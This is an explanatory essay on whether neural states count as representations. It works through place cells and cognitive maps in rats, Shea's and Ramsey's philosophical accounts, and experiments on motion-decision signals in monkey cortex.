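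The verdict can also depend on which effect we count as the behaviour. Activity in the human orbitofrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, can represent how rewarding an outcome would be. Other regions combine these values with knowledge of what each action leads to, and calculate which action is best. If the behaviour is this calculation, the mechanism that responds to the values may also be the one that generates the behaviour, in which case the orbitofrontal activity fails the test. If the behaviour is the person's reaching for an apple, the activity passes, because the motor system carries out the movement and different regions choose it. Butlin prefers to count the movement, partly because this fits his condition. The condition does not require brains to have consumers separate from their producers, which some philosophers doubt they have. Butlin can apply it to the honeybee, for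 example, without identifying any one system in the bee's brain as the consumer.

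## The rat's cognitive map

The honeybee's memory of where chrysanthemums grow might be a set of habits, such as turning left at an oak, or it might be more like a map. In the 1930s and 1940s, psychologists argued over the same two possibilities for rats. Many explained maze learning as a chain of stimuli and responses, in which the sight of a junction comes to trigger a right turn because right turns there have led to food. The American psychologist Edward Tolman thought rats also learn the layout of a maze.

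In an experiment that Tolman and Charles Honzik published in 1930, three groups of rats ran through a maze once a day. One group always found food at the end and made steadily fewer wrong turns. A second group never found food and improved only a little. The third group found food from the eleventh day onwards, and by the next day it was making about as few wrong turns as the group that had always been fed. It had evidently learned a good deal about the maze while getting no reward for correct turns. Psychologists call this latent learning.

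In 1946 Tolman and two colleagues tested whether rats could find a detour. They trained rats to cross a round table and follow a winding alley to food, which lay ahead and to the right. Then they blocked the alley and let the rats choose among 18 straight paths that fanned out from the table. Public Radio East's *Of Rats and Men* (2013) explains that rats that had only learned which movements led to food should have taken path 9 or 10, the ones most like the original, while rats that knew where the food was should have taken something like path 6, which pointed towards it. Path 6 was the most popular, though only about 36% of the rats took it.

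According to *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps*, the 1946 paper described the rats as expecting food at a certain place and did not mention maps. Tolman's article "Cognitive maps in rats and men" came two years later. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that later readers distorted it by reading it as an early explanation in terms of inner representations. Whatever Tolman meant, his experiments showed only how rats behave. "The rat has a map" could be a good description of that behaviour, like the remark about the chess program's queen, even if nothing in the rat's brain is a map.

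### Cells that fire at a place

In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky recorded single cells in the hippocampus, a curved structure deep in the brain, while rats moved about on a platform. Eight of the 76 cells fired mainly when the rat was in one part of the platform. Neuroscientists now call such cells place cells, and the area where one fires its place field. O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel argued in a 1978 book that the hippocampus is a cognitive map. They meant that it contains a framework of places, fixed to the surroundings rather than to the rat's body, which the rat uses to find its way. In 2005 a group led by May-Britt and Edvard Moser described grid cells in the entorhinal cortex, a neighbouring region. Each grid cell fires at many places, which form a regular pattern of triangles across the floor. Many researchers think this pattern helps the brain measure distances.

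Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, describes recordings from 32 place cells of a rat in a square arena. One cell fires only when the rat is in the top right corner, another when it is halfway down the left side, and together they indicate the rat's position very accurately. A researcher can make a map by drawing the cells' place fields on paper, but the cells themselves are not laid out like a map of the arena, because cells that lie side by side need not have neighbouring place fields.

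Shea therefore argues that the cells' sensitivity to places is not enough to show that rats have a cognitive map. If food appears whenever the rat pulls a lever in the top right corner, the rat could learn to pull it by connecting the corner cell to that movement, and the other 31 cells would be irrelevant. Engineers who build navigating machines have met the same limit. *A Brain-Inspired Model of Hippocampal Spatial Cognition Based on a Memory-Replay Mechanism* starts from the point that place cells and grid cells give an animal's present position, but planning a route also requires a link between its next action and its future position.

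### Ramsey's challenge

William Ramsey, who gave the example of the gun's firing pin, thinks scientists call too many things representations. In *Demands on a representational theory*, the opening chapter of his 2007 book *Representation Reconsidered*, he compares representations to the solid spheres of ancient astronomy. When astronomers believed that the stars circled the earth, a sphere holding the stars explained why they kept their relative positions. Once Copernicus had the earth turn instead, nothing needed to hold the stars, but he and others kept the spheres. Ramsey suspects that brain scientists and builders of neural networks have similarly kept a notion that was useful in older theories, which explained thinking as operations on symbols. He complains that in the newer theories, "representation" often means "little more than 'inner' or 'causally relevant' state".

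To meet Ramsey's job description challenge, anyone who calls an internal state a representation must show that it does a representation's job inside the system. In *Explaining Cognitive Phenomena with Internal Representations*, Gładziejewski (2015) gives maps and fuel gauges as familiar things that do this job, because they stand in for something else. Facchin explains in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge* that a theory of content does not meet the challenge by itself. For example, Dretske's theory can assign a content to the metal strip in a thermostat without settling whether the thermostat uses the strip as a representation or merely as a switch.

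If the cell for the top right corner only makes the rat pull a lever, it looks like a switch. Being in the corner activates the cell, and the cell starts the movement. Saying that the cell represents the corner would add little to this explanation, as with vasopressin and the kidneys. Ramsey calls this kind of detector, which only passes on an effect, a receptor.

A map's job as a representation is easier to recognise than a detector's. A walker can find out which of two villages is nearer by comparing distances on a map, without going there. The walker relies on the map matching the ground, and will choose badly if it doesn't. If other parts of the rat's brain use place cells in this way, the cells would count as representations because they do what maps do. Whether they are detectors or parts of a map therefore depends less on where each cell fires than on whether the brain uses the relations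 among them.

### When a system exploits a correspondence

A structural representation, such as a map, is a set of states whose relations to one another mirror relations among the things represented. Shea starts with the mirroring, which he calls a structural correspondence. Suppose a rule f pairs each vehicle v with a thing in the world f(v). A relation V among the vehicles then corresponds to a relation H among the things if, for every pair of vehicles,

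V(v₁, v₂) if and only if H(f(v₁), f(v₂))

On a road map, V might be "within 5 centimetres of each other" and H "within 5 kilometres of each other".

Such correspondences are too common to explain anything. If V can be any relation, we can pair the vehicles with things however we like and define V as whatever relation makes the formula true. By this standard, as Shea points out, the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London already corresponded to the towns, mountains and rivers of India. The British still went to great trouble to survey India, because they wanted a map on which a relation that people can easily see matched one that mattered to the colonial government.

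Shea turns this into two requirements. The system's own processing must respond systematically to the relation among the vehicles, and the matching relation in the world must matter to the system's function. A correspondence that meets both is exploitable. If it also helps to explain how the system succeeds, the system exploits it and the vehicles gain content from it.

The vervet monkeys' alarm calls fail the first requirement. We can easily order the three calls to match how high off the ground the predators usually are, with eagles above leopards and leopards above snakes. But a monkey that hears the eagle call looks up without comparing it with the leopard call, so the ordering makes no difference to what it does. The honeybee's dance fails less obviously, because different dances do stand for different directions in a systematic way. But a bee that follows one dance doesn't compare it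 with another before flying off. Shea concludes that the dances are an organised set of signals rather than a structural representation, because a system uses the parts of a structural representation together when deciding what to do on a single occasion.

The relation that matters between place cells is their tendency to activate one another. When a rat runs through several places in turn, their cells fire in the same order, and learning can strengthen the connections between them. When the rat is resting or asleep, activity in one cell then tends to set off the next. Cells for adjoining places therefore activate each other, although they may be far apart in the hippocampus. Shea supposes that a rat chooses a route by letting several such chains of activity run from its present position to the place with food, and following the one that finishes soonest. He admits that this is a simplification,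 and that in most models the activity spreads outwards from the food's location in all directions. Either way, the connections stand in for closeness on the ground. In Shea's view, the joint activity of two cells represents that their places are near each other.

### A map of four places

Imagine a rat that knows a nest, a bend, a corner and a food bowl, and has one place cell for each (n, b, c and f). It has often run from the nest to the bend, then to the corner and the bowl. On another day it wandered between the bend and the bowl through a gap in a wall, but it has never gone from the nest to the bowl through the gap. Four of the six pairs of places adjoin: nest and bend, bend and corner, corner and bowl, and bend and bowl. The cells for these four pairs, and no others, have come to activate each other, so Shea's formula holds for all six pairs.

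Before the rat leaves the nest, activity spreads from cell n. This activity can reach cell f in three steps, through b and c, or in two, through b alone. If each step takes the same time, the activity reaches f first by the shorter chain, and a rat that follows that chain will go through the gap, on a route it has never run from start to finish.

We can compare this rat with one that has the same four cells but has learned a fixed move for each place. Its cell n sends it to the bend, cell b sends it to the corner, and cell c sends it to the bowl.

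| Change | Rat with a fixed move for each place | Rat that follows the shortest chain |
|---|---|---|
| None | Bend, corner, bowl | Bend, bowl |
| Someone blocks the way from the bend to the corner | Stops at the bend | Bend, bowl |
| Someone cuts the link between cells b and f | Bend, corner, bowl | Bend, corner, bowl |

Blocking the way creates a detour problem like Tolman's, and only the second rat solves it. Cutting the link is the better test, because a rat might solve the detour problem another way. After the cut, each cell still fires at its own place, so a researcher who recorded the cells one at a time as the rat moved about would see no change. But the second rat changes its route, because it was relying on the link.

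The link between b and f can also be wrong even when each cell fires in the right place. If someone bricks up the gap overnight, the two cells will still activate each other in the morning, and the rat will set off for a gap that no longer exists. It knows where it is throughout, but it has misrepresented which places adjoin.

The example also shows why a map of this kind needs detectors. Of the 24 ways to pair four cells with four places, two fit the pattern of links. One is the correct pairing, and the other swaps the corner and the bowl. The links do not distinguish these two places, since both adjoin the bend and each other. The cells' firing identifies the correct pairing, because c fires when the rat is in the corner and f when it is at the bowl. Shea therefore thinks that correlation and correspondence together determine what place cells represent. He adds that a new cell not itself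 sensitive to any place could still come to stand for one through its links to the others, as an unlabelled dot on a map stands for a particular spot.

### Sequences before a choice

Researchers can look for such chains by training a decoder to match patterns in the cells' activity to a rat's position as it runs. They then apply the decoder to activity from when the rat is standing still. Adam Johnson and David Redish did something similar in 2007 with rats that had paused at a junction in a maze. The decoded position swept ahead of the rat, first along one arm and then along the other.

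Sequences also occur during rest and sleep. *Is there a pilot in the brain?* (2015) describes replay, in which cells that fired one after another on a journey fire again in order within about 50 to 100 milliseconds. In *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, Pfeiffer and Foster (2013) recorded brief sequences in rats in an open arena, where walls did not determine their routes. The rats alternated between searching for food in unpredictable places and returning to a well where they could expect it. Before the rats set off for the remembered well, the decoded sequences tended to run from the rats' current location to where they were about to go. This happened even when the rats had not made that particular journey before, as a map of linked places would allow.

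More recent work has separated the destination from the route, whereas many earlier experiments used one fixed goal or goals that required different paths. In *Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps* (2026), researchers decoded hippocampal activity from the three seconds before each journey, while the animals stood still at their starting point. They found sequences that differed depending on which destination the animals were about to head for.

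None of these results shows that the sequences guide the choice. Kay, Chung and colleagues (2019), in *Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus*, found that activity switched between representing two upcoming paths eight times a second. According to Neuroscience News' *Brain's 'GPS system' toggles between present and possible future paths*, the alternation grew stronger as the rats approached the junction but did not appear to directly control which way they went. In another experiment, *Hippocampal place cell sequences differ during correct and error trials* (2021), rats had to remember where they had just found food. As they gained experience, the sequences extended further ahead of them on both correct and incorrect trials, although the sequences differed in other ways. A rat with a map can still choose badly, but sequences that lengthen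 equally before good and bad choices are weak evidence that the lengthening improves the choices.

It is also unclear which part of the brain would be the reader. One candidate is the prefrontal cortex, which helps to control decisions. In *Multiple time-scales of decision-making in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (2021), about 38% of hippocampal cells and 24% of prefrontal cells fired more strongly on one side of the maze than on the other during inbound journeys. Activity in each region also predicted the rat's choice while the rat was still on the stretch shared by both routes. The prefrontal cortex therefore has the relevant information in time, but that information could have come from somewhere other than the hippocampus. Shea notes that the resting activity of a single place cell has no straightforward consumer, since it must combine with the activity of many others to affect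 behaviour.

A more direct test is to interrupt the activity. In 2012 Shantanu Jadhav and colleagues used electrical pulses to cut short the bursts in which most replay occurs, while rats were awake and learning to alternate between the arms of a maze. The rats had particular trouble with choices that depended on remembering where they had just been. This suggests that something in the bursts is useful to them. But the pulses silenced everything in the burst, so the experiment could not show that the benefit came from the order in which the cells fired.

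### Activating place cells

Robinson, Descamps and colleagues (2020), in *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior*, activated chosen place cells in mice and watched what the mice did. Earlier researchers had rewarded animals with brain stimulation whenever a certain place cell fired during sleep, and the animals visited that cell's place more often after waking. However, the reward was probably also paired with other cells that were active at the same moment. Robinson's team could target individual cells with light because they had genetically altered the cells to glow when active and to fire when lit.

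With their heads held still, the mice ran along a two-metre virtual track. To get sugar water, they had to wait in a reward zone for three seconds and lick at least three times. More than ten licks elsewhere ended the trial. In a typical session, the researchers recorded about 600 cells and found place fields for about 140. They then activated cells for the reward zone as the mouse passed the middle of the track, before it reached the zone. On average, only about 14 of the targeted cells responded, but the mice licked more at that point. The mice did not lick more when the researchers activated cells for the start of the track, or a larger number of cells with no place field.

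The mice seem to have behaved as if they were already in the reward zone. When the team activated start cells in the middle of the track, the mice more often ran past the zone, as if they thought they had further to go. So place cells have consumers, and the systems that control the mouse's licking and running are separate from the cells that affect them, as Butlin's condition requires. But the fixed-move rat in the four-place example would do much the same. If learning had connected reward-zone cells to licking and start cells to fast running, activating either group would produce what Robinson and colleagues saw, even if the mouse made no use of the relations between the two groups.

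Lai, Tanaka and colleagues (2023), in *Volitional activation of remote place representations with a hippocampal brain-machine interface*, tested whether rats can activate place cells for somewhere they are not. The rats first ran on a treadmill through a virtual arena to reach a series of visible goals, about 120 in 40 minutes. The researchers trained a decoder to estimate each rat's position from its hippocampal activity. They then disconnected the treadmill and used the decoder's estimate to set the rat's apparent position in the arena every tenth of a second. To reach a goal, a rat had to produce the hippocampal activity it would have had at a different place.

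Three of the four rats managed this without long training, and the fourth failed. A trip took them 15.1 seconds on average, compared with 6.9 seconds on the treadmill, although decoding accounted for a few seconds of the delay. To rule out luck, the researchers randomly reassigned each cell's activity to another cell and ran the decoder again. The simulated trips took much longer, so the rats had not succeeded just by making their whole hippocampus more or less active. The trips also took much longer when the researchers kept the rats' paths but shuffled the goals, so the rats were not wandering at random.

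In a second task, the rat stayed in the middle of the arena and its hippocampal activity moved a virtual object. Rats guided the object to a goal and kept it there, sometimes without moving the treadmill for many seconds (44 at the longest). This decoupling is impressive because the activity for a place persisted while the rat was somewhere else, and did not depend on the brief bursts in which replay occurs.

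The interface's consumer was a decoder that the researchers built, so the experiment shows what rats can do with these states when a machine responds to them, but not how the rest of the brain uses them. The rats could also see the goal and the effect of their activity. In *Closed-loop modulation of remote hippocampal representations with neurofeedback* (2025), researchers removed such cues and rewarded rats for activating the cells for a chosen place. The rats learned to do so, and switched when the researchers changed the target. The activity typically jumped to the new place without passing through the places in between.

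That jump matters for Shea's account because it shows that a rat can activate the cells for a distant place, but not that it can work out how to get there. In the four-place example, the rat would have activated f without first activating b. The evidence that the brain exploits links between place cells still comes mainly from the sequences before journeys, because none of these experiments changed the links while leaving each cell's place field alone. There is therefore a good case that the brain uses the states of place cells. It is also plausible that these states are parts of a map, but researchers have tested that less directly.

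### Shortcuts without a map

In 1996 the biologist Andrew Bennett argued that simpler processes could explain the shortcuts that scientists had credited to cognitive maps. An animal might recognise a familiar landmark from a new angle and head for it. In Tolman's maze a lamp shone near the food, so the rats that chose path 6 may have been heading for the light. An animal can also use path integration, tracking its own turns and distances to work out a direct line back to its starting point. The shortcut also may not be new to the animal. According to *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps*, Bennett concluded that the idea of a cognitive map was no longer useful. The review adds that textbooks usually present Tolman's result without mentioning the later studies, so students easily take it as settled.

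Later evidence also counts against inferring from shortcuts that the hippocampus contains a map. *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* (2023) reports that animals whose hippocampus was not working could still take new routes to a goal that stayed in one place. Someone who saw only those routes might have attributed them to place cells.

Bennett's objection is good against Tolman's argument but weaker against Shea's, which relies on activity inside the hippocampus as well as shortcuts. The simpler processes also involve representations. An animal that integrates its path has to keep an internal record of the direction and distance to its starting point. If someone picks the animal up and puts it down elsewhere, the record will be wrong, and the animal will head for the wrong place. The record represents only one location and is much less than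 a map, but the animal uses it to find something it cannot see.

The psychologist William Warren objects that what people learn about space often isn't like an ordinary map. In 2017 he and his colleagues had people walk through a virtual maze with two hidden "wormholes" that carried them smoothly between different parts of the maze. No flat map can show such a maze correctly. People still learned to find their way and used the wormholes, mostly without noticing anything odd. When asked to walk straight to a remembered object, they took directions that fitted a space with rips and folds. Warren concluded that people store something like a network of places connected by rough distances and angles, which need not fit together into one consistent layout.

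If rats are similar, O'Keefe and Nadel were wrong to expect a single framework with ordinary geometry. But the four-place rat's map is a network of places. The example specified no distances or angles, and a fifth place joined to the nest by a wormhole would only add a link. Warren's result therefore limits what the map represents but doesn't affect whether it is a representation, because a network can correctly represent which places adjoin without representing the straight-line distances between them.

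### Do structural representations pass the test?

Facchin accepts Ramsey's view of detectors but argues that structural representations do no better. He argues against Gładziejewski's account, which has four conditions: the vehicle resembles its target in structure, the system uses this resemblance to guide its actions, the vehicle can work when decoupled from the target, and the system can detect errors in it. A street map meets all four. A traveller can plan a trip with it while still in another country, and will discover any errors in it by getting lost.

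According to Facchin, who builds on earlier criticism such as Morgan's *Representations gone mental* (2013), some detectors have all four as well. A thermostat's metal strip grows longer as the room grows hotter, so the ordering of its lengths matches the ordering of temperatures. Defenders of structural representation reply that this match plays no role, because the thermostat would work just as well if the lengths came in some other order, as long as each length triggered the right response. Facchin answers that the order in time must matter. If the room goes from cool to warm to hot, the strip has to go through the matching states in the same order, or the thermostat will do the wrong thing.

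For the other two conditions, Facchin describes robots whose simple sensors control behaviour while nothing is stimulating them, or register a mismatch between expected and actual input. He then combines all four conditions in an imaginary smoke detector. Fires in a certain building also produce heavy fumes, which stay near the floor after the fire is out and never reach the detector on the ceiling. An engineer adds a capacitor, which stores charge while the fire burns and then keeps the alarm ringing until the charge runs out. A longer fire produces more fumes and more charge, so the alarm stops at about the time the fumes clear. A timer and a heat sensor switch the alarm off if there was no fire after all. The capacitor now meets Gładziejewski's four conditions, yet Facchin thinks it is obviously just a battery.

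Lee and Calder (2023), in *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)*, consider three replies. Defenders could look for a fifth condition, but nobody has yet proposed a convincing one. They could say that representation comes in degrees, and that a rat's map is a much richer case than a thermostat. Or they could accept that a few elaborate detectors are representations. This would not make the word "representation" trivial, because a single neuron that fires at a stimulus would still not count as one.

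Shea's account suggests a better answer to the thermostat example. The order of the strip's states matters only because each state has to be right when it occurs. The thermostat responds to the strip's present length and never uses a relation between two lengths. The rat in the four-place example, by contrast, uses the link between n and b together with the link between b and f before it takes a step. Requiring a system to use several parts in one decision would exclude the strip and include the map. Shea already requires this, for reasons unrelated to Facchin.

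The capacitor is harder to exclude, because its charge runs down in step with fumes that nothing is measuring. In this respect it is more like the sandpaper in Longuet-Higgins's robot than a firing pin. The engineer chose it because its charge falls as the fumes clear, and the alarm will stop too early if the match fails. Lee and Calder's last option is to call it a very crude model of the fumes, which isn't absurd. Facchin objects that we can understand the device without mentioning representation, but we could in principle describe every cell in a rat's hippocampus that way too. That description would leave out why the same links help the rat reach the food from many different starting points.

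*Neural Representations Unobserved* makes another criticism, that nobody has yet observed a structural representation in the activity of neurons at any scale. If this means that there is no evidence of one, it is too strong, given the sequences that Pfeiffer and Foster recorded. But the criticism is partly fair, because researchers match each cell to a place by finding where it fires most, and so start with the kind of correlation that any detector has. They would come much closer to observing a map in use if they cut or added a link between two place cells and found that the rat changed its route as the altered map predicts.

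## Motion signals in the monkey brain: information that is present and information that is used

In the part of a monkey's brain that responds to visual motion, neighbouring cells mostly respond to the same direction, so researchers can intervene more selectively there. Since the late 1980s they have recorded, stimulated and silenced these cells while monkeys judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. They found one signal that the brain clearly uses and another that it may be able to do without, though the second finding is disputed.

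### Changing what a monkey sees

In the standard task, a monkey keeps its eyes on a fixed point while dots flicker inside a circle elsewhere on a screen. Some of the dots move together in one direction, and the rest reappear at random places. After a second or two, the dots vanish and two lights appear, one for each of two opposite directions. The monkey looks at one light and gets a drink if it matches the direction in which the dots moved together. Researchers make the task harder by lowering the percentage of dots that move together.

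More than 90% of the cells in the middle temporal area (MT) fire most when something in one part of the visual field moves in a particular direction. Cells with the same preferred direction lie together in columns. In *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception*, Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990) report destroying a small part of a monkey's MT with a toxin. The monkey then needed three to eight times as many dots moving together to judge their direction, but only in the half of the visual field opposite the damage. It could still judge the orientation of stationary stripes there, so it had not simply lost sight or interest. It recovered within a week, whereas a monkey that lost all of MT on one side had a smaller but permanent deficit.

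The team also compared single cells with whole monkeys. They imagined an observer who knows only the firing rates of one cell and a matching cell with the opposite preference, and who chooses the direction preferred by the more active cell. For one cell, this observer would be right 82% of the time when 4.4% of the dots moved together. The monkey's threshold, the percentage it needed to do as well, was 6.1%. For 76% of the 60 cells studied, the threshold was within a factor of two of the monkey's. So MT carries enough information for the task, in a form that a very simple reader could use.

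*Cortical microstimulation influences perceptual judgements of motion direction* (Salzman, Britten and Newsome, 1990) tested whether monkeys use this information. The researchers passed a weak current into MT while the dots were on the screen, on a random half of the trials. The current was meant to activate roughly one column. It changed the monkeys' choices significantly at 30 of the 62 sites, and at 29 of those 30 the monkeys chose the column's preferred direction more often. At one site the current had the same effect as making another 7.7% of the dots move in that direction, and at another site the equivalent was 20.1%.

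The current had little or no effect when the dots were in a part of the visual field that the stimulated cells did not cover. This would be hard to explain if the current had simply pushed the monkey's eyes towards one of the lights. In one case the electrode passed between columns with opposite preferences, and stimulating two points a quarter of a millimetre apart shifted the monkey's choices in opposite directions.

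Stimulation made the column fire as if more dots were moving in its preferred direction, and the monkey chose accordingly. One would naturally say that the column misrepresented the dots. Baker and colleagues cite Parker and Newsome's standard that neural activity counts as a perceptual representation only if changing it changes the animal's judgements and preventing it makes them worse. Activity in MT meets both conditions. But none of these results depends on relations among columns, so an MT column could still be a detector rather than part of a map.

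### A strong signal with little effect

The lateral intraparietal area, or LIP, lies further along the route from the eyes to the control of eye movements. Many of its cells fire when a monkey is about to look at a particular place. If one of the two lights is at that place, the cell's firing climbs gradually while the dots favour that light and falls while they favour the other. The climb is faster when the motion is stronger. The firing looks like a running total of the evidence, and many researchers concluded that LIP adds up signals from MT until there is enough evidence for a decision.

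Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, recorded from both areas in two monkeys and then silenced each area with a drug. They first measured how well the cells' firing predicted the monkeys' choices. Suppose a monkey sees the same ambiguous motion many times, sometimes choosing the option a cell favours and sometimes the other. The cell's choice probability is the chance that it fired more on a random trial of the first kind than on a random trial of the second. A cell whose firing is unrelated to the choice scores 0.5.

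| | MT | LIP |
|---|---|---|
| Average choice probability | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Sessions with the area silenced | 6 | 21 |
| Drop in the monkeys' sensitivity to motion | 68.5% | 3.7% (not statistically significant) |

LIP activity thus predicted the monkey's choice better than MT activity did, but intervening in LIP was a worse way to change that choice. A simple vote shows how this can happen. Suppose 101 people each toss a coin to decide their vote, and the majority wins. One person's vote changes the result only if the other 100 split evenly, which happens about 8% of the time, so each person is on the winning side about 54% of the time. A clerk then records the result but mishears it three times in ten. The record matches the result 70% of the time, even though the clerk has no effect on it. Real MT cells are not independent like the coins, and LIP may do more than keep a record. But a high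 choice probability cannot show whether a cell is more like a voter or the clerk.

Katz and colleagues checked that the drug had worked. When they moved the dots to a part of the visual field that the silenced part of MT did not cover, the monkeys did well again. Silencing LIP did affect an easier task, in which the monkeys were free to look at either of two remembered spots. They chose the spot on the side opposite the silenced area about 9% less often, and their eyes landed less accurately there. In the dots task, silencing LIP did not change how much weight the monkeys gave to early and late motion, which might have happened if LIP were adding up the evidence. In six more sessions, the researchers put both lights on the side that the silenced LIP covers, so that the other half of the brain could not easily take over, and again found no clear change.

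They concluded that the decision signals in LIP may be a by-product, perhaps of feedback from other areas or of long training. They also allowed that LIP might contribute alongside other areas that can support the decision without it. If the signals are only a by-product, LIP contains usable information about the decision that the monkey does not use to make it.

### Effects that wear off

Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, silenced about one and a half times as much of LIP and followed four monkeys from trial to trial. Two judged moving dots, and two judged which of two flashes came first. In the first hundred trials, all four chose the light on the affected side less often than before. This bias had nearly gone after about 500 trials, although the cells were still silent. It was also weaker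 in later sessions in the three monkeys that received the same kind of drug as Katz's monkeys. Other parts of the brain had evidently learned to make up for the loss. The researchers write that a cause of a behavior need not be necessary for it.

This explains how Katz and colleagues could have missed a real effect, although they looked for signs of compensation within and across sessions and found none. It is less clear what the effect shows about LIP's running total. The monkeys became biased against one side but did not consistently become worse at telling weak motion from strong. A monkey that merely neglected one side of space would show such a bias too, and Katz's monkeys neglected one side in the free-choice task. Jeurissen and colleagues reply that we should expect a bias, because the LIP in the other half of the brain has evidence about both directions. That is reasonable, but it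 means we cannot tell from the bias whether the brain has lost evidence or has lost some interest in one of the lights.

Stimulation experiments give somewhat more support to the idea that the brain uses the information in LIP. In an earlier experiment that Jeurissen and colleagues describe, a current in LIP made monkeys slightly more likely to choose the light that the stimulated cells covered, and changed their response times by about as much as a change in the running total should. Katz and colleagues object that the current could have activated other areas connected to LIP.

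The answer may also depend on what the monkey has to do. Katz and colleagues silenced the part of LIP that covers one of the lights, and noted that nobody had yet silenced the part that covers the dots. According to the University of Chicago, Yang Zhou and David Freedman trained monkeys to look at a green spot if dots moved one way and a red spot if they moved the other. Freedman concluded that the region they studied, which includes LIP, helps monkeys make sense of what they see, perhaps more than it helps them plan the next action. *Nonlinear feedback modulation contributes to the optimization of flexible decision-making* (2025) similarly describes LIP's causal role as mainly evaluating what the monkey sees.

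Compensation also complicates the evidence about MT. Fetsch, Odean and colleagues (2018), in *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination*, gave MT cells a light-sensitive protein that let red light silence small groups of them within milliseconds. When the light cut firing by more than about 45%, the monkeys chose the cells' preferred direction less often, as if 2.1% fewer dots had moved that way. The monkeys could sometimes choose a small but certain reward instead of guessing, and the light shifted these choices to match. So MT seems to affect a monkey's confidence as well as its choice. But the effects faded over tens of minutes, and the light made little difference when the dots stayed on for more than about a third of a second.

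Someone who had tested only long displays might have concluded that monkeys do not use these cells. Katz and colleagues probably saw a large and lasting effect in MT because they silenced a far larger region, which left the brain with less to use instead. If silencing cells does not change behaviour, that is therefore only weak evidence that their signal is unused, unless researchers silence nearly all of it and test behaviour before the brain has time to adjust. A change in behaviour can also wrongly suggest that a signal is used, as the zebra finches that recovered their song showed.

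Even within MT, some information about the choice has no influence on it. Hou, Laamerad and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex*, recorded local field potentials, which are voltage fluctuations that reflect the activity of many cells, including the signals they receive. They then used a drug to silence the cells' firing in MT, and in another visual area, V4, in monkeys that were judging shapes. The fluctuations weakened but continued, and those at 30 to 70 cycles per second still predicted the monkeys' choices, with an average choice probability of 0.526 before the drug and 0.521 after it. Because the silenced cells could not send anything onwards, this correlation must come from signals that reach them from elsewhere.

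Faster fluctuations, at 70 to 150 cycles per second, stopped predicting the choice when the firing stopped. Hou and colleagues consider this consistent with a causal role. But these fluctuations closely follow the firing of nearby cells, so we would expect the drug to disrupt them whether or not the brain uses them.

### Patterns in brain scans

Researchers rarely have a medical reason to put electrodes in a person's brain, so most evidence about human representations comes from scanners. Functional magnetic resonance imaging measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue, each containing a great many neurons. Researchers train a decoder on patterns in these changes across many blocks and test whether it can identify, for example, which kind of shape a person was looking at.

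In 2007 Mark Williams, Sabin Dang and Nancy Kanwisher asked whether people's brains use the patterns that such a decoder finds. They scanned people who were sorting shapes into categories and making a fair number of mistakes. The patterns in early visual cortex and in the lateral occipital complex, a later region that responds to objects, both contained information about the category. In the later region, this information was stronger when people answered correctly than when they made a mistake. The early patterns distinguished the categories about equally well either way, so the differences a decoder picked up there did not seem to determine the answers.

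In 2019, J. Brendan Ritchie, David Kaplan and Colin Klein made a more general argument against what they called the decoder's dictum, the assumption that if we can decode information from a pattern of brain activity, we have strong evidence that the pattern represents it. A decoder will use any difference that improves its accuracy. Suppose people find one category of picture slightly harder than another. A decoder might separate the categories by how much effort people were making, and so succeed in a region that has no information about the pictures themselves. Even if the decoder picks up the category, some later part of the brain must also be able to extract it for the pattern to count as representing it.

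A simple decoder's success shows at most that some reader with suitable connections could extract the information. Such decoders do resemble neurons, which roughly add up weighted inputs, and a defender of decoding could appeal to that resemblance. But a decoder can use signals from anywhere the scanner measures, while a neuron gets inputs only from the cells that connect to it. The decoder also assigns weights to blocks of tissue rather than to individual cells.

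Ritchie and his colleagues recommend linking a decoder's results to people's behaviour. For example, if the brain sorts pictures much as the decoder does, people should be quicker with pictures that the decoder classifies easily. This is a better test than decoding alone, and Williams's team used a similar one, but it still only establishes a correlation with behaviour. The lateral occipital complex passes this test, but LIP easily passes a similar one, choice probability, without being necessary for the task. The test is therefore better at raising doubts about whether the brain uses a pattern than at confirming that it does.

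### What reads a neural signal?

The monkeys evidently use the signals in MT, but this does not tell us which part of the brain reads them. LIP and several similar areas are candidates. The superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps control eye movements, is one step further on. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* (2023) reports that monkeys with an inactivated superior colliculus took longer to decide, especially when the motion was weak, as though they needed more evidence. If LIP keeps a running total of the evidence, the superior colliculus could be the consumer that ends the decision when the total is high enough.

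But the superior colliculus also sends signals back to LIP, and inactivating the colliculus seems to have slightly slowed the build-up of LIP's firing. So each area may both produce signals for the other and consume the other's signals.

A single area can also contain more than one signal, and perhaps the cells that read one of them. In *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations*, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2026) trained two monkeys to report a decision about the direction of moving dots in two stages. A monkey first looked at a neutral blue target to indicate that it had finished deciding, and only later looked at a red target to indicate the direction. Among 3,566 recorded LIP cells, largely separate groups carried information about when the monkey would finish deciding (the "when" group) and which direction it would choose (the "what"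 group). From about 200 to 300 milliseconds after the dots started to move, chance variations in the "what" group increasingly predicted later variations in the "when" group.

The "when" group may therefore be reading the "what" group. But the researchers recorded these cells without changing their activity, so both groups may instead get the same signal from elsewhere, with one getting it later. Silencing the "what" group and checking whether the monkey still stopped at the right time would help decide between these explanations.

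The philosophers Rosa Cao and Peter Godfrey-Smith doubt that this search will produce a neat list of producers and consumers. Theories like Millikan's work well for beavers, where the producer and the consumer are different animals. In much of the brain's processing, states in the same network affect one another, and the network that produces a state often later uses it.

Cao argued in 2012 that we should not treat single neurons as the readers either, because a reader should be able to gain something from the world by responding well to a signal, and to vary its response to some extent. A neuron that gets input from MT has little ability to do either. It responds to chemicals at its surface, and it cannot by itself earn the drink that the monkey gets for judging the dots correctly. Cao concluded that neurons have little or no access to information about the world as such, and that the real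 reader is the whole animal.

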